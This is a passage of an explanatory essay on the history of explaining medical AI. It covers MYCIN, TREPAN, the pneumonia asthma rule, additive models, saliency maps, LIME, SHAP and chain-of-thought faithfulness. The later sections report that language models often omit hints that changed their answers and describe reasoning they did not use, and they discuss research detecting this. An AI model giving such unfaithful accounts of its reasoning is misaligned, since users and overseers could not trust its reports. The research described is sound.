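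The sheet is also faithful, since the program only adds up its entries. Pain at night counts for 179 because it was six times as common among past patients who had ulcers. MYCIN had no such data behind a strength of .8, which came from an expert's judgment. But a count of patients does not explain how an ulcer causes pain at night, so a student would still lack the kind of reason Clancey and Swartout wanted.

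Simply adding the weights gives the wrong probability when symptoms tend to occur together. Suppose every patient with pain at night also gets up to take an antacid, and no one else does. The second symptom adds no information, but the program would count the weight of 179 twice and put the probability of an ulcer at 90 per cent instead of 60. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones also used, reduces this problem by fitting all the weights together, so that the weight is divided among overlapping symptoms. The total is then more accurate, but each weight depends on which other symptoms are in the model, so the physician can no longer check it just by counting the patients who had that symptom.

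### Networks that diagnosed heart attacks

Neural networks made it even harder to tell how much a single finding contributed to a diagnosis. *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction* (1991) describes one of the best-known early medical networks, which diagnosed heart attacks. The emergency physician William Baxt trained it on the records of 351 patients admitted to hospital because they were likely to be having a heart attack, and tested it on 331 people who came to the emergency department with chest pain. The network detected 97 per cent of the heart attacks and correctly ruled one out in 96 per cent of the other patients. The physicians treating the same people achieved 78 and 85 per cent.

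The number of articles on neural networks in the Medline database rose from 2 for 1990 to 473 for 1998, according to Dybowski in *Neural Computation in Medicine*.

A typical network of the time had one layer of units between the findings and the answer. Each unit multiplied every finding by a weight, added up the results and passed the sum through a curve, and the output combined the units in a similar way. Because of the curve, the effect of one finding depends on the others. Suppose a unit switches on only when its sum exceeds 1, and that sweating and an abnormal heart tracing contribute 0.6 each. Neither has any effect alone, but together they switch the unit on. No single number for sweating would be right for every patient, so it cannot have a fixed entry on a balance sheet. (Shapley values, which became popular much later, divide such joint effects among the findings by a rule.)

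Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt had already objected to such programs in *Evaluating Black-Boxes as Medical Decision Aids* (1990), which drew on their own study of neural networks. They were concerned that physicians could not inspect the programs' reasoning, as with the statistical programs that Kulikowski had called black boxes. Good results on patients can partly make up for this, as they do with some drugs. Baxt's test provided such results, but only from a single teaching hospital. A physician at another hospital, with different patients and habits of recording symptoms, could not have told from the network itself whether those results still applied.

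In 1992 Baxt reported which findings most influenced his network's output. They included some that earlier research had not shown to be strong signs of a heart attack. This might be a discovery or a fault in the data, and a list of influential findings is not enough to tell which.

Physicians also had no easy way to correct a network. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, point out that medical knowledge missing from the training data is difficult to add. Gorry had made much the same complaint about his own program.

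### A readable copy of the network

Some researchers left the network unchanged and built a readable copy of it. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that does this. The copy is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in an answer.

1. It runs the training cases through the network and records the network's answers, which replace the true diagnoses.
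2. It looks for the question that best separates the cases the network calls diseased from those it calls healthy. A question can take the form "does the patient have at least two of these three findings?"
3. If too few cases reach a branch to choose the next question reliably, it makes up more cases that fit the branch and gets the network's answers for them. In the published tests it considered at least 1,000 cases for every question.
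4. It next extends the branch where another question could do most to improve the match with the network. A branch that 30 per cent of cases reach, with 10 per cent of them answered differently from the network, scores .3 × .1 = .03. It comes before a branch with 10 per cent of cases and 20 per cent disagreement, which scores .02.
5. It ends a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every case there, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

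Many earlier rule-extraction methods worked only with networks of a particular design. TREPAN needs only a model's answers, so it could also copy other kinds of opaque model, as the later method LIME can.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four sets of data, including the records of 303 heart patients. On patients not used in training, the network was right in 84.5 per cent of cases and TREPAN's tree in 81.8 per cent. A standard program that learned a tree directly from the patients reached only 71.0 per cent, and its tree was larger, with about 18 questions compared with TREPAN's 12. TREPAN likely did better partly because the standard program could learn only from the recorded patients, whereas TREPAN could use the network to classify as many invented patients as it needed.

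The tree gave the same answer as the network for 94.1 per cent of the test patients. Craven and Shavlik call this figure fidelity, but it measures only how often the two agree, not whether the tree describes how the network reached its answers. Suppose that asthma patients almost always wheeze. If the network relied on asthma and the tree relied on wheezing, they would agree on nearly every patient. They would disagree about a patient who had asthma but did not wheeze, and a physician who trusted the tree would wrongly believe that the network relied on wheezing.

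High agreement is also easy to reach when one answer is much more common than the other. If a network predicts death for 10 per cent of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everybody agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but explains nothing. A tree with high agreement can also miss a dangerous pattern that affects only a small group. If 3 per cent of patients have a certain disease, a tree that handles all of them differently from the network can still reach 97 per cent agreement. Even a tree that agrees with the network on every patient repeats the network's mistakes.

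Craven and Shavlik judged how understandable the trees were by counting the questions in each tree and the conditions in those questions, and did not ask physicians to read any of the trees.

### Eight ways to predict death from pneumonia

The best-known case of a dangerous pattern in a medical model comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh. Its members included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers, and Rich Caruana, who worked on neural networks. They wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom physicians could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

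Cooper and colleagues' 1997 study compared eight methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would survive, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Each method learned from 9,847 of the records and was tested on the other 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. The researchers measured each model's error rate, the share of its predicted survivors who died. When about 30 per cent of the patients were predicted to survive, every model's error rate was below 1.5 per cent. At every level from 10 to 60 per cent, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

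The models differed far more in size. One version of logistic regression used nine findings and ten numbers, few enough for a paper form. The neural network used all 46 findings and about 600 weights. On these figures, a hospital would have lost little by choosing the logistic regression, which its physicians could read.

Buchanan's group contributed a program that learned production rules. One of its rules predicted survival if the patient was under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood was above 47.5. The program calculated the strength of each rule from its successes and failures among past patients. Each rule was easy to read, but a finished set contained 204 rules on average. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger sum, so the explanation of a prediction was partly a comparison of these sums.

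Another paper from the project shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) varied the program's penalty for classifying patients who died as low-risk. When this penalty equalled the one for the opposite mistake, the rules were right about 90 per cent of the patients, but they classified nearly everyone as low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When it was 30 times the other penalty, accuracy fell to 45 per cent, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients classified as low-risk died, which met the physicians' standard of about 1 per cent.

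### The rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened when the project's researchers considered using their models on real patients. From one dataset, the rule-learning program had learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Physicians know that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

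Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die in intensive care, 20 per cent would die at home, and 11 per cent of all other patients die. The records don't include the death rate for asthma patients at home, so a model trained on them associates asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital then uses the model to choose which patients to send home, it will send home the asthma patients, and their risk of death will rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

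Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because the asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care and mostly survived. A model with the rule would therefore score slightly better than one without it. The model predicts who dies under the usual treatment, but the physician needs to know who would be safe without it. To get from one to the other, Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed in 1997 that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They knew that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital in a trial would settle the matter, but it would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

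The project decided not to use its neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that the main reason was that the researchers had no good way to find other patterns like the one for asthma. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially thorough treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The networks had surely learned about asthma too, they write, but the researchers could have retrained a network without the asthma patients or removed asthma from its inputs. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

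The choice sacrificed some accuracy. Caruana and colleagues score each model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. On one of the project's two datasets, they report .86 for the neural network and .77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the gap was only about .02. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues tested eleven models on newer records that included people treated at home, and a neural network did best. They argued that even small improvements in prediction are likely to bring significant benefits for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia. Withholding an accurate model can therefore harm patients too, though nobody measured whether using it would have harmed them more.

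The asthma story has become a standard argument for models that people can read, and it rests largely on the 2015 account by Caruana and colleagues. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the findings but do not mention the rule. The 2015 account gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The pattern is not in doubt, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the old hospital records. The claim that intensive care caused it is a plausible medical judgment.

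The case also shows that readable rules are not enough. Someone who knew about asthma had to read the rule and object, much as the expert did in Davis's session with TEIRESIAS. A strange pattern that sounded medically reasonable might have been accepted.

### Curves that a physician can redraw

The new model was a generalized additive model, a type that, according to Bau, the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani devised in 1986. It works like the balance sheet, except that a finding can have a curve instead of a fixed weight:

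log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + ...

Each f is a graph that shows how many points a value adds or subtracts. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. A straight line fits temperature badly because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Caruana and colleagues let the program learn the shape of each graph from the data. They also added ten terms for pairs of findings, such as age and cancer, and a physician can view each term as a coloured map.

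For an average patient the baseline is about -2.2, or a 10 per cent risk of death. An age of 86 adds about .35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the total, it comes to -.85, or a risk of about 30 per cent. The physician can see how much of the increase is due to age and how much to the fever.

The model was also accurate, scoring .858 on the hospital patients, against .843 for logistic regression and .849 for the better of two methods that are much harder to read. The published comparison does not include a neural network, but the old one would score about .86 if it led logistic regression by .02. In this case, people could have had a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

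The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. One is to delete the graph, which leaves the others unchanged. The other is for an expert to redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert has to choose how far to raise it, because the records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to estimate the amount. Caruana and colleagues do not report testing whether either repair would lead to better decisions about patients.

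The graphs revealed other suspicious patterns that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive treatment. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the records listed a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients. The database used 0 for any value that was normal or missing.

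Other details were harder to interpret, such as sudden rises in risk at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance and access to care, and that physicians may have treated patients over 85 differently. But they warn that such jumps could also come from chance or from findings missing from the records. The graphs accurately explain the model's predictions, but those predictions are based only on which things occurred together in the data. Adding or removing a finding and retraining the model could change the remaining graphs.

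Reading every graph is practical with 56 terms. The same paper describes a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It learned from 195,901 patients and had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed, for each patient, the six terms that raised the risk most. For one patient with a 93 per cent risk, all six were drugs, including several for cancer and one for nausea from chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.5 points, which multiplies the odds of returning by more than four. (Caruana and colleagues write that the odds triple, but their figures give the higher number.) A physician could infer from this list that the patient was having aggressive treatment for a cancer that was not responding well.

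For another patient, the top four terms were the numbers of hospital stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. These overlap so much that their separate scores mean little, although their sum may be sound. Such lists would also have been a poor way to find the asthma problem. They put the terms that raise a patient's risk first, and asthma had appeared to lower it, so asthma would have been near the bottom of a list of thousands of terms, where nobody was likely to read.

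## How do explanations of deep networks differ from the early ones?

Caruana and colleagues could delete the graph for asthma from their pneumonia model because it was a separate part of the calculation. A deep network stores whatever it has learned about asthma in many weights that it also uses for other things, so researchers have had to find other ways to explain these networks. The term "explainable AI" is older than most of these methods, and one of the first programs given that name worked much like MYCIN.

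### Soldiers who answered questions

The name XAI goes back at least to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game in which US Army captains practised commanding about 120 simulated soldiers. The captain gave each platoon an order, and the program divided it into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building became one task for the squad that guarded the perimeter and another for the soldiers who went in, followed by a task for each floor and room. Captains who saw only the final movements might think their orders had no effect, or blame the program for failures their orders had caused.

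The XAI part of the program kept a log of each mission, which could contain tens of thousands of entries. In the review afterwards, the trainee could stop the replay, click on a soldier and choose one of five questions about the platoon. The questions covered the platoon's mission, progress, division of soldiers, casualties and ammunition. The program answered by filling in an English template with data from the log. In one sample answer, the 2nd platoon's mission is to clear a building by securing its perimeter and assaulting it.

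Van Lent and colleagues name MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems among the work that prompted theirs. Like MYCIN, their program did not include the reasons behind its knowledge. It stored the order of the steps but not the reason for it, so a trainee could not find out why the platoon should secure the perimeter first. The developers thought writing a reason for every task would be too much work. They hoped a later version would derive the tasks from basic principles, much as Swartout's XPLAIN had derived its rule about calcium.

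Early versions also answered questions about smaller units. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The answers were faithful to the program's behaviour, but a trainee might have learned its mistakes from them, as a medical student might have copied the arbitrary order of MYCIN's questions. Nobody had yet tested whether the explanations helped. In a 2003 Army evaluation, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the reported results did not cover its explanations. Lane, Core and colleagues began to add an intelligent tutor in a follow-up, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*.

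### DARPA takes up the name

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) call the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter", although their review lists work from those years on Bayesian networks, tutoring systems and military simulations. Interest revived in the 2010s with the success of deep networks. In May 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a four-year programme that made the name "XAI" widely known.

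*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Only the first ability resembles MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, which explained one consultation at a time. A physician using MYCIN would have had to work out without its help which kinds of patient it handled badly.

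Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, notes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was a member of the twelfth team. DARPA expected the teams to follow three strategies. The first was to change a deep network so that it learned features people recognise or produced explanations along with its answers. The second was to use interpretable models, which people can read directly. The third was to treat a finished model as a black box and build a simpler approximation from its answers, as TREPAN had done in the 1990s.

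About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online marketplace. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the main lessons in general terms, without the figures behind them. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were more useful when the system was wrong. (The 1993 experiment with trainee anaesthetists could not have found that explanations help more when the system is wrong, because the program was right in every case.) The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

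### Which pixels matter?

Many deep networks classify images by computing a score for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia". The simplest way to explain a score is to measure how much it would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This is the gradient, written

∂S/∂x,

where S is the score and x the brightness of the pixel. A program computes the gradient for every pixel and displays the results as an image, called a saliency map, in which the most influential pixels stand out. If the score were a plain weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients would be w₁ and w₂, the same numbers that a balance sheet of evidence would use. In a deep network they differ from image to image, so each map applies to one image and to very small changes in it.

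Gradients can miss an important pixel. Suppose a score is twice the pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. If the brightness is 1, darkening the pixel slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 even though the pixel is responsible for the entire score.

A method called integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and brightening it step by step until it becomes the real image. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the average is 1. The brightness changes by 1, so the spot gets 1 × 1 = 1, which is the whole score. The pixels' shares add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

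One variant, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels and highlights broad regions. Another, guided backpropagation, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives sharper and more attractive maps.

MYCIN's rules specified the finding that mattered, but a saliency map, even an accurate one, shows only which part of an image influenced the network. If the map highlights the lower left of a chest X-ray, a radiologist still has to guess whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a mark on the film.

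### A simple copy of one decision

Like TREPAN, LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs only a model's outputs. It explains a network's prediction that a patient is at high risk as follows.

1. It makes many variations of the patient's record, each with some findings changed or left out.
2. It gets the network's answer for every variation.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are more like the real patient.
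4. It fits a short weighted sum of findings to these answers, and chooses the weights that make the following total as small as possible: the sum, over all variations, of similarity × (network's answer - copy's answer)².
5. It presents the weights in the copy as the explanation.

TREPAN's tree had to imitate the network for all patients, whereas LIME's copy only has to match it for cases similar to one patient's. Héder calls these global and local explanation. The local copy can be much simpler, just as a short enough piece of a curve looks straight.

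Someone using LIME has to decide how similar a variation must be to the original case to count, and a different choice can give different weights. Some variations may also be impossible, such as a pregnant man. The training data included no such patient, so the network's output may mean little, but LIME still uses it.

### Sharing out the credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. To apply them to a prediction, one starts from a baseline, such as a patient with no findings, and adds the real patient's findings one at a time. Each finding gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. That change can depend on which findings were added earlier, so a finding's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

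Calculating the values exactly soon becomes impractical. For the 46 findings in the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, it would require the model's output for up to 70 trillion combinations. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore approximates the values.

These numbers can hide how a program combines findings. For example, one program has a single rule that gives 0.8 if findings A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, while another adds 0.4 for each finding present.

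| Findings present | Output of the rule | Output of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When a patient has both findings, the rule adds nothing for the finding that comes first and 0.8 for the second. Each finding comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The formula adds 0.4 for each finding in either order. Each finding therefore has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both programs.

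If the laboratory then reports that finding B was a mistake, the rule's output drops to 0 and the formula's only to 0.4. A physician could not predict this from the Shapley values. A trace in MYCIN's style would make it obvious, because it would list either one rule with two conditions or two separate contributions. (MYCIN itself would have combined two rules of 0.4 into 0.64, so the formula is not one of its own.)

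The other methods can also give the same numbers for both programs. If LIME counted all four combinations equally, its copy would have weights of 0.4 and 0.4 for either program. For the rule, however, the copy would predict 0.6 for this patient instead of 0.8, so a user who checked the fit would have some warning. Integrated gradients also give 0.4 and 0.4 for both programs if the rule is written as 0.8 × A × B.

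Each Shapley value is a correct average, but two averages cannot contain all the information in a table of four outputs. Researchers have extended the method to report the joint effect of each pair of findings, which would distinguish the rule from the formula, but 46 findings form 1,035 pairs. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline patient already has finding A, the rule's entire 0.8 is attributed to B.

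### Maps that hardly changed

By 2018 there were many kinds of saliency map, and researchers often preferred those that looked most convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map for an image, such as one of a bird, then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and made a new map each time. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned about birds, so a map that explains how it recognised a bird ought to change.

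Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers' weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the answer no longer resembled the original.

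In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without any training. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may conclude that the network used the bird, even though the outline came mostly from the photograph.

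Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a saliency map of a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there. They therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify each picture by only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

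This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But its maps barely changed on the ordinary images of the 2018 test, and people mostly use such maps on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that ignores the model cannot explain it. They worry more broadly that the test is too easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), for example, every method passed on a set of artificial images, so the test could not help anyone choose between them.

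Researchers still use this test as a minimum requirement. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both versions in its review of evaluation methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first version to a new type of image network, and the network's maps changed greatly.

### Looking for parts inside the network

The methods described so far relate a network's inputs to its output. Other researchers study what happens in between. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something people recognise, such as fur or a wheel, and for circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another.

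A network might have a pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture contains fur, but not use that pattern to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the output changes. In DARPA's programme, a team led by the company Charles River Analytics used this method. According to Gunning and Aha, the team looked for a network's internal versions of familiar concepts, systematically included or removed them, and built a model of cause and effect from the results.

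In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

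The school method that the model gives as its explanation justifies the answer 95 well, but it does not describe how the model reached it. The method is correct and easy to repeat, so it is the better explanation for a pupil learning addition, but an engineer who wants to know when the model will make mistakes needs to know about the two paths.

Circuits resemble MYCIN's history tree more closely than any saliency map does. But MYCIN's programmers had named every part of the tree before the program ran, whereas researchers have to discover a network's features and then name them. The name they choose may fit most of what a feature responds to but not all of it.

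### Reasoning written in English

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can look much like a MYCIN trace, with steps leading to a conclusion, and it is far easier to read. But MYCIN recorded each step as it applied a rule, while a language model produces its steps the same way it produces any other text, and they are not guaranteed to match the calculation in its layers.

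A chain of thought can be part of the calculation that produces a model's answer. Each word the model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so the model can use what it has written, as a pupil uses notes in long division. LIME instead explains a network by fitting a simpler model to imitate it, and the network never uses that simpler model.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an instruction that warns models of two ways to be unfaithful, both of which researchers have tests for. A model can state something that does not represent its true reasoning, or it can leave out something that was important in reaching the answer.

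Researchers look for omissions by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model chooses answer B to a medical examination question, but switches to C when the question includes a hint that a professor favours C. If its chain of thought discusses only the patient's symptoms, it has left out the hint that changed its answer. A reconstructive explanation of an expert system's advice could also leave out what determined the advice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which are trained specifically to work through problems in writing. The rate at which these models acknowledged the hints they relied on was often below 20 per cent.

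Other evidence is more favourable. Chua and Evans (2025) found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that they tested only hints in which the user suggested an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models' reasoning can mention influences that their final answers omit, so a student who sees only the answer may miss them.

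To find written steps that played no part in a model's answer, researchers cut the text short, reword it or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If someone inserts "6 + 9 = 14" and the model still arrives at the correct answer, 95, it probably did not depend on that line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses inserted errors in this way and finds that the importance of the written steps varies with the difficulty of the task. A model may need written steps for a hard sum but not for an easy one. Testing it on easy questions could therefore make its written reasoning seem less important than it would be in a difficult diagnosis.

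Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. For each word of the reasoning, their system VERITAS uses gradients between layers to describe in words how ideas emerge and pass through the network. A second program learns from these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The method also works on other datasets and types of model. But the descriptions are themselves post-hoc explanations, so someone has to check that they are faithful too.

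A chain of thought is useful to a physician when it contains a visible mistake, such as the wrong age for the patient. If it does not mention a factor, that is much weaker evidence that the factor did not influence the model's answer.

### What the early programs had, and lacked

| | Early expert systems and tutors | Methods for deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | People wrote down facts and rules | The network learns weights from data, and people interpret them later |
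| Faithfulness | High when the program translated its own rules | Varies with the method, so researchers have to test it |
| Justification | Absent from MYCIN; XPLAIN derived it from medical facts | Absent from saliency maps and Shapley values; language models write reasons that may not have affected the answer |
| Dialogue | Fixed commands and a small vocabulary | None with a map; almost any question with a language model |
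| Fit to the user | Student models and ratings of expertise | Usually the same map for everyone; language models can adjust to what users tell them |

Language models nearly reverse MYCIN's strengths and weaknesses. MYCIN needed users to state every question in full, but it answered from a record of which rules had failed. A language model can understand a short follow-up such as "and why not streptococcus?" It can also explain why tetracycline stains children's teeth, and adapt the explanation to a specialist or a first-year student. But it composes its answer about streptococcus afresh, without such a record.

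Readers can use a textbook to check what a language model writes about tetracycline, but not whether that knowledge led the model to reject the drug for a particular child.

### Old lessons or a new problem?

In *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Clancey and Hoffman (2021) argue that research on intelligent tutoring systems had already taught many lessons about explanation that apply directly to XAI. Mueller and colleagues, including Clancey and Hoffman, predicted that developers would have to relearn many of the early lessons. They compare the new methods with the first expert systems because developers of both have mainly tried to expose a program's inner workings and neglected what the user knows and wants.

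A saliency map is the same for a radiologist and a student, as MYCIN's display of Rule 037 was. Research on tutoring systems gives some support for instead planning explanations around what a learner is trying to do. Mueller and colleagues cite a test of SHERLOCK, a tutor for finding faults in electronic equipment. Apprentices with three years' experience used it for about 25 hours and then outperformed technicians with ten years or more. The researcher who ran the test credited realistic practice, so the result isn't evidence for explanations alone. Clancey (2019) argues that explanations should fit the task in other kinds of work too. A pilot with seconds to react and a planner with weeks need different explanations, so designers can't leave explanation to a separate module added at the end.

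The complaint of neglect is less fair to DARPA's programme, which funded Clancey and Hoffman's work and required experiments with users. One of its teams, at Berkeley, also planned explanations that would take account of the user's beliefs.

Biran and Cotton, whom Mueller and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that explanation faced "unprecedented difficulties" because models had become more complex, more common and more independent. Héder considers "black box" an odd name for a network, since anyone with access can examine every number in it but still not understand it, a problem Héder calls "epistemic opacity". Most of a deep network's weights have no known meaning by themselves, unlike the numbers in Kulikowski's black boxes.

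No method yet extracts a set of rules like MYCIN's from a large network, so finding out what a network did is a largely new problem. The tutoring research applies directly to the old problem of deciding what to tell a particular student or physician about what the network did.

### Rudin's way out

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start for decisions with serious consequences. She argues that a simple explanation of a complex model has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which those are.

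This argument is strongest against copies of a network, such as TREPAN's trees, and weaker against more limited explanations. For example, the statement "Covering this part of the X-ray lowers the score" can be completely true of a network without being a substitute for it.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful findings such as age and temperature. DARPA's programme started from the opposite assumption. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph in which deep learning is the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, but the graph, which they call "notional", plots no measurements. The pneumonia studies mostly support Rudin's view, because the readable model with curves did slightly better than two much less readable methods. The type of readable model matters, however, because plain logistic regression had done clearly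 worse than the neural network on one dataset.

A presentation from the Lucy Institute (2024) cites Rudin's paper and calls for more awareness of the "problematic limitations" of post-hoc methods in education.

Rudin's advice is harder to follow when a program has to read X-rays or answer a student's questions in English, because the input is not a short list of meaningful findings. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples and display both. A person can see which example the program used, but a deep network still computes how similar the parts are.

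## Do present-day explanations meet the early goals in clinics and classrooms?

The 1993 experiment with trainee anaesthetists could not show whether explanations help people judge a program's advice, because the program was right in every case. Later experiments, in which some advice is wrong, can distinguish understanding from persuasion, two of the five purposes that the Stanford group listed in 1984, because an explanation that only persuades makes physicians follow both good and bad advice more often.

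### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 real cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats, and did not correct the model's mistakes.

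| Format of the advice | Advice correct | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 63 to 80% |
| A chain of thought leading to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

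Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought helped radiologists notice the model's errors. It did much better than the list of five, which may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped considering other possibilities. But the comparison with the diagnosis alone doesn't support their conclusion. When the model's diagnosis and its reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6 per cent of the time without one. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty (94 per cent) as when it was sound (91 per cent), so they may not have checked the reasoning closely.

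The advice with a chain of thought was also slightly more accurate. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, while the bare diagnosis was right in 15. The chain of thought kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically. They found no significant effect when they included only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the format of an explanation matters, but weak evidence that explanations helped the radiologists judge the advice better.

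Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful. The trainee anaesthetists had also failed to notice much difference, so asking users is still a poor way to find out what effect an explanation has.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

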